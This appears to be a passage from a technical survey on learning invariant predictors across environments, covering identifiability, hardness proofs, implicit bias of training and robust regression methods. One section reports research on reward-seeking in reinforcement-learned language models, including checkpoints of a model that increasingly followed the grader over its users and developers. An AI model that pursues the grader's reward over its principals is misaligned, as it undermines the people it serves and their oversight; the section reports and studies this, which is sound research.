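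The running example shows nearly the same scaling. Rejecting x₂ by its residual variances takes about 1,600 observations per environment when the environments have s = 1 and 1.1, but about 20 when they have s = 1 and 2. The number of observations falls by a factor of 84, compared with the 100 that the formula predicts.

The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least a constant times γ². If the eigenvalue is smaller, it replaces γ² in the formula, and a single poorly exposed direction determines how much data is needed. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the estimation problem behaves regularly near the true subspace.

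### Experiments on diversity and search

The simulations in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* use 20 features, four of them invariant, and four environments unless otherwise stated. Four environments are far fewer than 17, but the algorithms only have to choose four features from the list of 20. There are 4,845 ways to do this, and the algorithms don't have to consider mixtures of features. The accuracy in the table is the share of selected features that are invariant.

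| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Sample size from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Number of invariant features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Choosing four of 20 features at random gives an expected accuracy of 0.20, so at γ = 0.1 selection was no better than chance. The improvement in the third row is larger than it appears, because random choice would score 0.40 with eight invariant features and 0.15 with three.

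Exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best polynomial-time method tested, with up to 27 times fewer samples. (A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) On a fixed dataset, accuracy rose steadily with more computing, from testing features one by one, through greedy and beam search, to testing every set. Exhaustive search takes little computing with 4,845 sets, but choosing ten features from 100 would mean testing about 17 trillion. A better fast method may exist among those that were not tested.

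In one version of Colored MNIST, γ is the difference between the two environments' probabilities of a wrong colour. With γ = 0.4 and 500 training images, a model that saw no colour reached 82% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 72% for IRM and 69% for pooled training. With 2,000 images, they reached 93%, 91% and 90%. This version is considerably easier than the original task, where label noise limits invariant models to 75%.

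The paper also varied diversity on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the misleading feature. On both datasets, the misleading bias shared by the environments serves only as a proxy for diversity. This bias is 0.9 in the low-diversity setting and zero in the high-diversity setting. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of cases, whose error Group DRO is designed to minimise.

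| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (γ = 0, then 0.8) | Pooled training | 54% | 76% |
| | IRM | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | Pooled training | 76% | 89% |
| | IRM | 82% | 90% |
| | Group DRO | 85% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | Pooled training | 68% | 84% |
| | IRM | 74% | 86% |
| | Group DRO | 79% | 87% |

Every method improved, but the results for CelebA and Waterbirds are weak evidence about identification. Pooled training, which ignores the environments, gained 13 percentage points on CelebA and 16 on Waterbirds, and a weaker misleading relation would be enough to explain those gains. IRM's lead over pooled training shrank from six points to one on CelebA and from six to two on Waterbirds, whereas more informative environments would be expected to increase it. On Colored MNIST, IRM led by seven points even at γ = 0, where the environments are identical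 and comparing them provides no information.

The paper proposes estimating diversity from the features of an ordinary pooled model. For each feature, one computes the correlation with the label in every environment and takes the range. The estimate is the median range over all features. Between the two settings, it rose from 0.12 to 0.45 on Colored MNIST, from 0.18 to 0.38 on CelebA and from 0.22 to 0.42 on Waterbirds. If the estimate is small, the paper recommends collecting more varied environments before collecting more data from similar ones. However, the median can stay near zero when a strongly shifting relation affects fewer than half of the features.

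### Why finding an invariant set is hard

ICP and the exact version of EILLS both go through all subsets of the inputs, and each additional input doubles the number of subsets. With 25 inputs, there are about 34 million subsets, and both methods took more than half an hour in the experiments reported in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

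Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth on all problems unless the widely held conjecture P ≠ NP is false. They consider two environments whose covariances are known exactly. The task is to decide whether some non-empty set of inputs has the same non-zero best linear fit in both. Checking a given set takes only two regressions, but deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which P ≠ NP rules out.

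The proof translates a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a search for an invariant set. A 3SAT problem has m clauses, such as "a or not-b or c", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Seven of the eight ways to set the three variables in a clause make it true. Gu and colleagues create one input for each of these seven settings of each clause, plus one extra, for a total of d = 7m + 1 inputs.

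In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each has covariance 1 with Y. The best fit on any set therefore gives every input in it the coefficient 1, and an invariant set must have the same coefficients in the second environment. The covariances there are as follows:

- Every input has variance 5d.
- Two clause inputs have covariance 1 if they conflict, which means that they belong to the same clause or give some variable opposite values. Otherwise their covariance is 0.
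- The extra input has covariance 1/2 with every clause input.
- Y has covariance 5d + 1/2 with every clause input and 5d + m/2 with the extra input.

For all coefficients to equal 1, each input's covariances with the members of the set, including itself, must add up to its covariance with Y. For a clause input in the set, this means

5d + (number of conflicts) + (1/2 if the set contains the extra input) = 5d + 1/2

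The number of conflicts is a whole number, so the set must contain the extra input and no conflicts. For the extra input, the condition is

5d + (number of clause inputs in the set)/2 = 5d + m/2

so the set has exactly m clause inputs. Since inputs from the same clause conflict, there is one from each clause, and together they describe an assignment that makes every clause true. Conversely, every such assignment gives an invariant set. A fast test for invariant sets would therefore be a fast test for 3SAT.

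This translation preserves the number of solutions, so a 3SAT problem with one solution becomes a problem with one non-empty invariant set. Gu and colleagues combine it with a 1985 technique of Valiant and Vazirani, which adds random constraints to a 3SAT problem. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions, and with reasonable probability exactly one is left at some stage. A polynomial-time algorithm that worked only when the answer is unique could therefore be used to solve every NP problem with high probability. The identification condition of EILLS holds in these cases, so the difficulty remains even when there is only one non-empty invariant set and it can be identified.

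Gu and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when invariance is required of the whole conditional distribution, when each input is correlated with only a bounded number of others, or when every set that is not invariant violates invariance by a clear margin. Approximation is also hard: for any fixed ε > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm must have an error of order d^(−ε) or more on some problems. Whether a constant error is unavoidable remains open. More data cannot remove this error, because the algorithm already has the exact covariances. In sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods such as the lasso achieve a reasonable prediction error even when they cannot find the best set of inputs.

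### Hardness when learning from samples

The hardness theorem in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* concerns random samples instead of exact covariances, and it rests on a stronger assumption. It posits a source of data (Z, Y) in which Y depends on Z only through a hidden direction v with few non-zero entries. Exhaustive search can find v from a moderate number of samples, but by assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can. The construction draws data from this source in every environment and adds one environment-specific feature:

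W = μ_e·Y + noise of variance 1

The invariant feature is the combination of Z along v, so an algorithm that recovers it also finds v, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments with different μ_e are enough for the construction.

The assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, the task of finding a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random network, but the paper does not derive it from that problem's conjectured hardness. The source of the difficulty also differs from that in the theorem of Gu and colleagues. Here the misleading feature W is easy to detect because its covariance with Y changes between environments. The hard part is finding v, which would be just as hard in a single environment without W. The paper's theorem thus shows that invariant learning can be hard because sparse prediction is hard. In the problems built from 3SAT, prediction within each environment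 is easy, but the search for invariance takes time.

Neither theorem implies that typical datasets are hard. The linear Gaussian model behind the critical sample size has a simple solution when F has full rank. The solution is to compute the vector of covariances between Y and the inputs in each environment, take the differences between these vectors, and discard the directions of the differences, as ISR-Mean does with class means. In the running example, the covariance vectors are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 2). Their difference is (0, 1), which points along x₂, so discarding that direction leaves x₁.

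### Structures that make the search tractable

This subtraction is an instance of one of four structures that, according to the paper, permit efficient or nearly efficient recovery:

- The invariant features involve only a few inputs, so the search can stop at small sets.
- A matrix of contrasts between environments has a clear gap between the eigenvalues of invariant and environment-specific directions.
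- The correlations of environment-specific features with Y change visibly, while those of invariant features stay constant.
- Invariant and environment-specific features are uncorrelated within each environment, so one can test them one at a time.

If the change in correlation with y across environments separates invariant from environment-specific features by a margin Δ, screening features one at a time takes a number of observations per environment proportional to log(d·|E|)/Δ². The requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, d. In the running example, the correlation of x₁ with y is 0.71 in both environments, while the correlation of x₂ with y rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

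Gu and colleagues give a condition that reduces the number of sets to test. In the simplest case, the causes of Y are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. Each cause then has a constant coefficient when it is the only input, so only the d single inputs need testing, instead of all 2^d sets. More generally, if every cause belongs to some invariant set of at most r inputs, only sets up to that size need testing. With 100 inputs and r = 2, there are 5,050 of them. The condition holds if the causes fall into groups of at most r that are uncorrelated with one another, or if no environment disturbs anything upstream of Y. In the earlier example with y = u + v + noise, where u also influences v, raising the noise of v changes v's coefficient when v is the only input. Therefore v belongs to an invariant set only together with u, and r must be 2. A later section covers an estimator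 that Gu and colleagues base on this condition.

Knowing how the environments arise can remove the search over subsets altogether. Wang and colleagues study additive interventions, in which all causal coefficients stay fixed and environments differ only in the disturbances added to the inputs. Take the running example with s = 1 throughout, and let a second environment raise the variances of x₁ and of the noise in x₂ by 1 each. The error of a·x₁ + b·x₂ then rises by

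(1 − a − b)² + b²

which is zero only for a = 1 and b = 0. The causal predictor is therefore the only one with equal errors in both environments.

Two environments are generally enough for recovery, however many inputs there are, if one has a larger disturbance than the other in every direction. Either one can also be a weighted average of several environments. With three inputs and three environments that each disturb a different input by the same amount, the condition fails, but adding an undisturbed environment satisfies it. The result holds even with hidden common causes.

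The method, NegDRO, minimises the largest error over the environments plus a penalty on the gap between the largest and the average error. This objective is not convex, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their condition and with a large penalty, every stationary point (a point where gradient descent can stop) is close to the causal coefficients. Their algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time. The guarantee does not cover the original running example, where the coefficient s changes and the predictor (1/2, 1/2) also has equal errors in both environments.

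When no such structure is available, an exact search can still skip many sets. In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) score each set by how much its best linear coefficients and its error differ between environments. In the running example, with the two differences weighted equally, x₁ scores 0, x₂ scores 0.10 and the pair scores 0.14. At s = 2 and s = 1/2, x₂ happens to have the same coefficient in both environments, but it still scores 0.36 because its error differs.

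The empty set also scores 0, so their estimator adds prediction error to the objective, as EILLS does. An on-off variable for each input records whether the set includes it. Letting these variables take fractional values makes the problem convex. A computer can solve the convex problem quickly, and its minimum is a lower bound for the original. For example, if the bound for all sets that contain x₂ is higher than the objective at the best solution found so far, the solver discards those sets, which are half of the total. It can also stop early and report how far its current solution could be from the optimum.

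The same program can test whether an input is a cause. It finds the lowest score among all sets that leave the input out. If even that score is too high to be due to sampling noise, every invariant set must contain the input. Like ICP, this test controls the rate of false positives even when the data do not identify all the causes, though here the guarantee is for large samples. The worst-case running time still grows exponentially, as expected from the theorem of Gu and colleagues.

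## When ordinary training discards the varying features

The methods so far add a test, a penalty or a search to ordinary training. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* that, without these additions, plain gradient descent can learn the invariant part of a signal and leave out the varying part, as long as each step uses data from a single environment. If each step mixes data from all environments, the same procedure learns both parts.

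### A shared signal and a varying one

The setting is matrix sensing, the task of recovering a matrix from random linear measurements of it. Each input X is a d × d matrix of random numbers, and the target in environment e is

y = ⟨X, A*⟩ + ⟨X, A⁽ᵉ⁾⟩

where ⟨X, A⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. A* is the same in every environment and combines a few directions, each with strength 1. A⁽ᵉ⁾ combines a few other directions, whose strengths change from one environment to the next. These strengths do not average to zero, so the predictor with the lowest pooled error includes the average of A⁽ᵉ⁾.

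The same equations describe a small neural network in which each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. Each direction corresponds to a neuron. Some neurons have the same effect on y in every environment, while the effect of the others varies.

The learner fits a matrix of the form UUᵀ. In the simulations with d = 100, U has 10,000 entries, more than the 8,000 measurements in each batch. The algorithm, HeteroSGD, works as follows:

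1. Set U to α times the identity matrix, where α is a small number such as 0.001.
2. Pick an environment at random and take a batch of data from it.
3. Take one gradient step on the squared error of that batch, with a large step size η.
4. Repeat, and stop after a number of steps proportional to log(1/α)/η.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues use pooled stochastic gradient descent (pooled SGD), which differs only in that each batch contains data from all environments.

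### How alternation shrinks a weight

Suppose there is one invariant direction with weight r and one varying direction with weight q, so that the fitted strengths are r² and q². If we ignore sampling error and any overlap between the directions, each gradient step multiplies the weights by simple factors:

r ← r·(1 + η(1 − r²))

q ← q·(1 + η(z − q²))

Here z is the true strength of the varying direction in the environment used for that step. In the simulations, z is 1 − M or 1 + M with equal probability, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is M. The step size is 0.05.

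For M = 10, z is −9 or 11. While the varying weight q is small, a step multiplies it by 0.55 when z is −9 and by 1.55 when z is 11. These factors average 1.05, the same factor by which the invariant weight grows each step. But one step of each kind multiplies q by 0.55 × 1.55 = 0.8525, so the typical factor per step is √0.8525 ≈ 0.92. After 100 steps, the invariant weight has grown about 130-fold, while q has typically shrunk to about 0.0003 of its starting value.

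The average of q over many runs still grows by 5% per step, because of the few runs in which z = 11 comes up unusually often. About 7% of runs have a larger q after 100 steps than at the start. Xu and colleagues therefore use a small power of the weight in their proof sketch to reduce the influence of these rare runs. In this example, the average of q^0.1 falls by about 0.7% per step.

With mixed batches, the strengths average out within each batch. Each step then multiplies both q and r by about 1.05, and both weights approach 1. The varying weight also grows when the steps are very small. At η = 0.01, the factors are 0.91 and 1.11, and their product is 1.0101.

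In general, the varying weight typically shrinks if the product of the two factors is below 1:

(1 + η)² − η²M² < 1, or M² > 1 + 2/η

For η = 0.05, this requires M above 6.4, but in the simulations the misleading signal had already disappeared near M = 5. Early stopping can explain the difference, because the invariant weight takes about 142 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1, and at M = 5 the varying weight is still small by then. The table does not include the slowdown as weights approach their final values.

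| M | Factors for the varying weight | Typical factor | Typical varying weight after 142 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 and 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.80 and 1.30 | 1.02 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.55 and 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.00000001 |

At M = 5, the varying weight would typically catch up after about 210 more steps, so training needs to stop before then. At M = 10, the weight keeps shrinking, but above M = 29 the product of the factors is below −1, so the weight grows in magnitude and keeps changing sign.

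### What the result requires

The condition M² > 1 + 2/η implies that M exceeds 1, so the varying signal must be negative in one of the two environments. If it is positive in both, both factors are above 1 and the weight grows. In the photograph example, having 80% of cows on pasture in one collection and 90% in the other would not be enough, because one collection would have to show most of its cows in the desert.

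Ordinary training fails to discard x₂ in the running example for this reason. Once x₁ has its correct weight of 1, the covariance between the prediction error and x₂ is 0.5 at s = 1 and 1 at s = 2. Both are positive, so both environments push the weight on x₂ upwards. EILLS can identify x₁ from the same two environments.

The shrinkage also depends on how the model represents its weights. Because the fitted strength is a square, each gradient step multiplies q by a changing factor, which causes the shrinkage. In an ordinary linear regression, each step instead adds a correction to the weights. If we train this regression on the running example with a randomly chosen environment at each step, and the step size is small enough for training to be stable, the long-run average of the weights is (10/19, 6/19), which is exactly the pooled solution.

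The theorem for HeteroSGD covers any number of varying directions. It requires, for each direction,

variance of the strength / (1 + |mean strength|) > M₂

and every strength must stay below M₁ in absolute value. The first condition resembles the bias-to-variation ratio in EILLS. The step size must lie between 24/M₂ and 1/(64·M₁). Given enough measurements per batch, the distance between UUᵀ and A* is then at most of order log(d)·√(d/m), where m is the batch size.

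The constants in this theorem require much stronger heterogeneity than the simulations do. A suitable step size exists only if M₂ is more than 1,536 times M₁. Since the variance cannot exceed the square of the largest strength, the varying signal must be over 1,536 times as strong as the invariant one in some environment. For the simulated case M = 10, the step size would have to be both above 0.48 and below 0.0014, which is impossible. The evidence that ordinary training discards the varying features under moderate heterogeneity therefore comes from the simulations and the informal calculation.

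Several other conditions limit the result:

- The invariant and varying directions must be nearly orthogonal. Random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are, but features such as x₁ and x₂, which are strongly correlated, are not.
- The varying directions must be the same in every environment and must hardly interact. Xu and colleagues report that recovery fails when the interactions are as large as the strengths themselves.
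- The target contains no noise apart from the varying signal.
- Someone has to group the data by environment, or the data must arrive from one source at a time.

Xu and colleagues prove a contrasting theorem for mixed batches, assuming that the two sets of directions are exactly orthogonal and that every varying direction has a mean strength of 1. Pooled SGD then approaches the sum of the invariant signal and the average varying signal. It stays at least a fixed distance from A* throughout training, so stopping early would not recover A*. In a simulation with three invariant and two varying directions, pooled SGD learned both kinds, although its batches were twice as large as HeteroSGD's.

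In these cases, discarding the varying signal raises the training error only slightly. At M = 10, a model that has learned only the invariant signal has a mean squared error of 101, and adding the average varying signal lowers it to 100. At the threshold M² = 41, the errors are 42 and 41. In the running example, by contrast, using x₂ nearly halves the training error. The shrinkage therefore removes features that help little on average, but not a feature like x₂, which helps in both training environments.

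Xu and colleagues conjecture that heterogeneity and randomness in the training steps are both necessary, but that having more parameters than data may not be.

### Models that fit their training data perfectly

HeteroSGD succeeds without fitting its training data perfectly, since the invariant solution leaves the varying signal as error. Large neural networks often do fit their training data perfectly, which is called interpolation. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that in a simple classification setting, no learning rule that classifies every training case correctly, even by a tiny margin, satisfies the invariance conditions they study. They also prove that an algorithm they designed not to interpolate finds an invariant classifier in the same setting. They tested the theory on simulated data and on Waterbirds.

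Earlier experiments had found that common invariance penalties do little in networks large enough to fit the training data exactly. This can happen with the IRM penalty, for example. With squared error, a model that predicts every training target exactly has zero error in every environment, so the gradient in the penalty is also zero. The penalty is therefore the same for a model that relies on shape and one that relies on background and has memorised the exceptions.

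Memorising exceptions can even favour the misleading feature. In process A from the impossibility theorem for unlabelled environments, a network that follows the invariant feature X₁ has to memorise 25% of the mixed cases, compared with 15% for one that follows the misleading feature X₂. A network that ends up relying on X₂ may still have learned X₁. A later section covers attempts to use such features by retraining only the last layer.

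### When pooled training comes close to invariance

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large differences between environments also help pooled training that uses no special batches. They use this to explain why pooled training sometimes matches methods designed for new environments.

Their regression example is the running example with s = 1 and adjustable noise. If the noise in y has variance b and the noise in x₂ has variance c, least squares gives

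weight on x₁ = c/(b + c)

weight on x₂ = b/(b + c)

With b = 0.5 and c = 1, these are 2/3 and 1/3, as before. If c is much larger than b, the weight on x₂ approaches zero and pooled training finds the invariant predictor. Zheng and Teng reason that c can become large while b stays constant only if c grows across environments, which makes the environments differ.

When several environments share the same b and differ in c, pooled least squares depends only on the average of c, so one environment with a large c would do as well as several with the same average. For example, two environments with c = 0.1 and c = 1.9 give the same weights as two with c = 1. In the simulations, pooled training came closer to the true coefficients with thirty environments than with three, but the thirty environments also had a much larger average c, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of heterogeneity.

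They also state that pooled training finds the invariant predictor whenever the causal relation between inputs and target is linear and unaffected by the environment or by other variables. This is correct if the inputs include the causes of y but none of its effects, and no hidden common cause interferes. It fails when an effect of y is among the inputs, as in their own regression example, where the weight on x₂ is b/(b + c).

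According to a further theorem, if environments differ enough, any estimator agrees with the true labelling rule in most of them. The theorem cannot hold as stated, because it would also apply to an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the same wrong rule. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on an error rate, as if it gave an upper bound.

The experiments on Colored MNIST are more informative. Zheng and Teng kept the probability of a wrong colour at 0.1 in the first training environment and set it to 0.2 or 0.5 in the second. The table shows accuracy in the test environment, where the probability was 0.9. One version of IRM fixes the output scale at 1, as in the original method, and the other trains the scale.

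| Method | Second environment at 0.2 | Second environment at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM, fixed scale | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| IRM, trained scale | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Pooled training on images without colour | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Pooled training improved by 21 percentage points, but it still relied on colour. Swapping the colours of the test images changed its accuracy by 27 points, down from 57 points when the second environment's wrong-colour probability was 0.2. For IRM with a trained scale, the change fell from 72 points to 10. In a further test, Zheng and Teng raised this probability in steps from 0.2 to 0.55, and the accuracy of pooled training rose by about 6 points for every 0.1.

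The change from 0.2 to 0.5 also reduces how often colour agrees with the label in the mixed training data, from 85% to 70%, while shape agrees in 75%. The best classifier for the mixed data therefore switches from following colour to following shape, and its test accuracy would rise from 10% to 75%. A single environment with a wrong-colour probability of 0.3 would produce the same change.

Differences between environments can help pooled training only by changing the mixture. For example, two environments with wrong-colour probabilities of 0 and 0.3 produce the same mixture as two that both have a probability of 0.15.

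*When Shift Happens* offers hidden confounding as another explanation for the good results of pooled training. It also uses hidden confounding to explain why predictions in new environments often improve when a model uses all available inputs, including those that do not cause y. For example, if an unobserved variable h influences y, an input that measures h can improve the prediction even if it does not cause y. A model restricted to the observed causes of y would lose that information.

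### Stable relations that nobody wants

Varied training data favour stable relations, whether or not the designer intended them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an example from reinforcement learning, where training makes rewarded actions more likely. An agent received a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. More levels with the coin in that position would not have corrected this. The agent would have needed some levels where running right did not reach the coin, just as the relation between x₂ and y has to change in some environment.

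Reward can be a stable relation of this kind. A language model may train on programming, mathematics and writing tasks, but a grader assigns the reward in all of them. Learning what the grader rewards can therefore increase reward on every task, while a trick for one type of task helps only on that type.

Training on more tasks favors a general strategy over tricks that each work on only one task. Suppose that 200 updates are divided equally among the tasks, and that each update on a task multiplies the odds of any strategy that works there by 1.05. The general strategy gains from all 200 updates, while each trick gains only from those on its own task. If the general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than each trick, it stays 1,000 times rarer with one task, but ends up 1.5 times as common with four tasks and 6.5 times as common with ten. Useful general skills benefit in the same way.

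*Physics of RL* studies this effect in a toy model of reward-seeking, meaning reasoning aimed at the reward itself. In the model, more diverse training can make up for even a very low initial probability of such reasoning. The boundary between learning reward-seeking and not learning it is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial probability against training diversity.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a model's trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it in experiments on different reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. It is meant to help developers find the pressures behind unwanted traits and change them.

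The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of reproductive success. In a small model with a finite set of actions, the reward depended on an action's hidden quality, and the trait was correlated with that quality. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely following the equation. A trait can therefore spread without causing the reward, just as a pooled regression gives weight to x₂ even though x₂ does not cause y.

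*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator equation, which predicts how common a behaviour becomes from its initial frequency and its reward advantage over the alternatives. The developers fitted a single learning constant to one training run, then compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 runs. The equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would increase or decrease under different reward functions, using the same constant and measurements taken before reinforcement learning began.

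Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Neither experiment varied the diversity of training while holding the amount fixed, so neither tests the hypothesis that diversity favours reward-seeking.

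## What to predict with when environments are too alike

Training environments can be so alike that only a very large sample shows which features are invariant, as with s = 1 and s = 1.1 in the running example. They can also agree by coincidence, as with s = 2 and s = 1/2. An analyst who still needs predictions must decide how much to rely on x₂.

Pooled training on s = 1 and s = 1.1 gives the weights (0.65, 0.34). This predictor has a lower error than x₁ alone for any new s between 0.43 and 3.58. At s = 1 its error is 0.33 instead of 0.50, but at s = −2 it is 2.05. The interval was similar for the predictor trained on the original pair, s = 1 and s = 2. If new environments usually resemble the original pair but sometimes have s = −2, x₁ alone has the lower average error only if s = −2 in more than about 13% of them.

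Several methods fall between the extremes of the pooled predictor and the invariant one. They minimise the largest error over a limited range of shifts. They differ in which shifts they include, and most have a parameter that sets how large the shifts can be.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume that the data include an anchor A. This is a variable that moves the system from outside and that no other variable influences, such as an environment label. For a coefficient vector b, let P_A(y − bᵀx) be the part of the prediction error that a linear regression on A can predict. The method minimises

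E[(y − bᵀx − P_A(y − bᵀx))²] + γ·E[(P_A(y − bᵀx))²]

When A is an environment label, the second term measures how much the average error differs between environments. The method removes the anchor's influence from all variables before fitting when γ = 0, and is ordinary least squares when γ = 1. As γ grows further, it approaches instrumental-variable regression, which uses only the variation the anchor produces.

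For linear structural causal models, the objective equals the largest error over a set of shifts added to the variables. These shifts lie in the directions the anchor moved the system in training, and their squared size is at most γ times that of the training shifts. The anchor may act on y or on hidden variables, which instrumental-variable regression does not allow. In that case the method no longer identifies causal effects, but its guarantee still holds.

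In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, h is a hidden variable, and

x = A + h + noise

y = x + 2h + noise

where h and both noise terms have variance 1. The weight on x works out to 1 + 2/(2 + γ). If a new environment replaces A by a constant t, the errors are as follows.

| γ | Weight on x | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
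| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Infinite (causal effect) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, anchor regression is worst-case optimal for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.2, in either direction. It still beats the causal coefficient for shifts of up to about 3.5.

A predictor's error depends on which variable shifts as well as on the size of the shift. If h rather than x shifts by t, the causal predictor's error grows by 4t², while the least-squares predictor's error grows by only 1.8t². A causal coefficient protects against interventions on the inputs but not on hidden causes of y.

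Anchor regression with an environment label uses only differences in means between environments. In the running example, every variable has mean zero in every environment, so the penalised term is zero for all predictors and the method returns the pooled solution for every γ.

### Shifts in variance as well as in means

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the idea to any change in the noise. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), needs a reference environment whose disturbances are the smallest. With R₀ as the error there, R_e as the error in environment e, and weights ω_e that add up to 1, it minimises

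R₀(b) + γ·Σ ω_e·(R_e(b) − R₀(b))

At γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is pooled least squares. Let S_e be the matrix of second moments (average squares and products) of the noise terms in environment e. If the causal coefficients are linear and constant, DRIG minimises the largest error over all new environments whose noise has a second-moment matrix of at most

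S₀ + γ·Σ ω_e·(S_e − S₀)

where "at most" applies in every direction. The disturbances may affect y and hidden variables too.

Take the earlier additive version of the running example, with s = 1 throughout and the variances of x₁ and of the noise in x₂ higher by 1 in the second environment. With equal weights, DRIG gives x₂ the weight 1/(3 + γ) and x₁ the rest, so that the two add up to 1. In a new environment that raises both variances by t, the errors are:

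| Predictor | Weight on x₂ | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIG, γ = 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 1.44 |
| DRIG, γ = 1 (pooled) | 1/4 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 1/8 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| x₁ alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

DRIG is the best linear predictor at t = γ/2, and it beats x₁ whenever t is below γ + 1.5. Anchor regression would return the pooled row for every γ, because no mean has shifted. When the environments differ only in their means, the two methods are the same.

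Shen and colleagues also compare DRIG with group DRO, which minimises the largest error among the training environments. Group DRO has no parameter for the size of future shifts, so it cannot guard against shifts larger than those in training.

### Causal Dantzig and causal regularisation

If environments only add disturbances to the inputs, the causal coefficients themselves may be identifiable without any search over subsets. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, assume that these disturbances are uncorrelated with the existing noise and leave y's own equation alone. For the causal coefficients β, the average product of each input with the error y − βᵀx is then the same in every environment. Subtracting one environment from the other gives a linear system:

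G·β = Z

G is the change in the inputs' second moments, and Z is the change in the average products of the inputs with y. With one input, the method is the same as the earlier covariance shortcut, which works despite hidden common causes. The method also works when the inputs are measured with error, as long as the error has the same distribution in every environment.

In the additive example, the system is a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, so the solution is (1, 0). If one environment is undisturbed, the data identify the causal coefficients if and only if every input is disturbed in some environment. If some inputs are never disturbed, the system has several solutions. Each solution has the same error distribution in any new environment that disturbs only the inputs disturbed in training, however strongly.

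The estimate is unstable when environments are similar, because G is then close to zero. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues mention this weakness in *CRUSH*. In the additive example, with 1,000 observations per environment, the standard error of the weight on x₂ is 0.05 when the variances rise by 1 and 0.45 when they rise by 0.1.

Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, therefore add the difference in error to the pooled error instead of solving the system exactly. With an undisturbed environment 0 and a shifted environment 1, they minimise

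½(R₁ + R₀) + (λ/2)·(R₁ − R₀)

This objective equals the largest error over shifts up to (1 + λ)/2 times as strong as the observed one, with strength measured in second moments. Pooled least squares (λ = 0) therefore protects only against shifts up to half as strong as the observed one, while λ = 1 protects against shifts up to its full strength. As λ grows, the solution approaches Causal Dantzig. For two equally weighted environments, the objective is the same as DRIG's with γ = 1 + λ, but Kania and Wit do not allow disturbances to y.

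The original running example shows how much these methods depend on additivity, because a coefficient rather than a noise term changes between s = 1 and s = 2. Causal Dantzig returns (2, 0), which has an error of 1 in every environment, no better than predicting zero. DRIG approaches (5/7, 3/7) as γ grows. That predictor has an error of 0.36 in both training environments but 2.56 at s = −2, where the pooled predictor does better.

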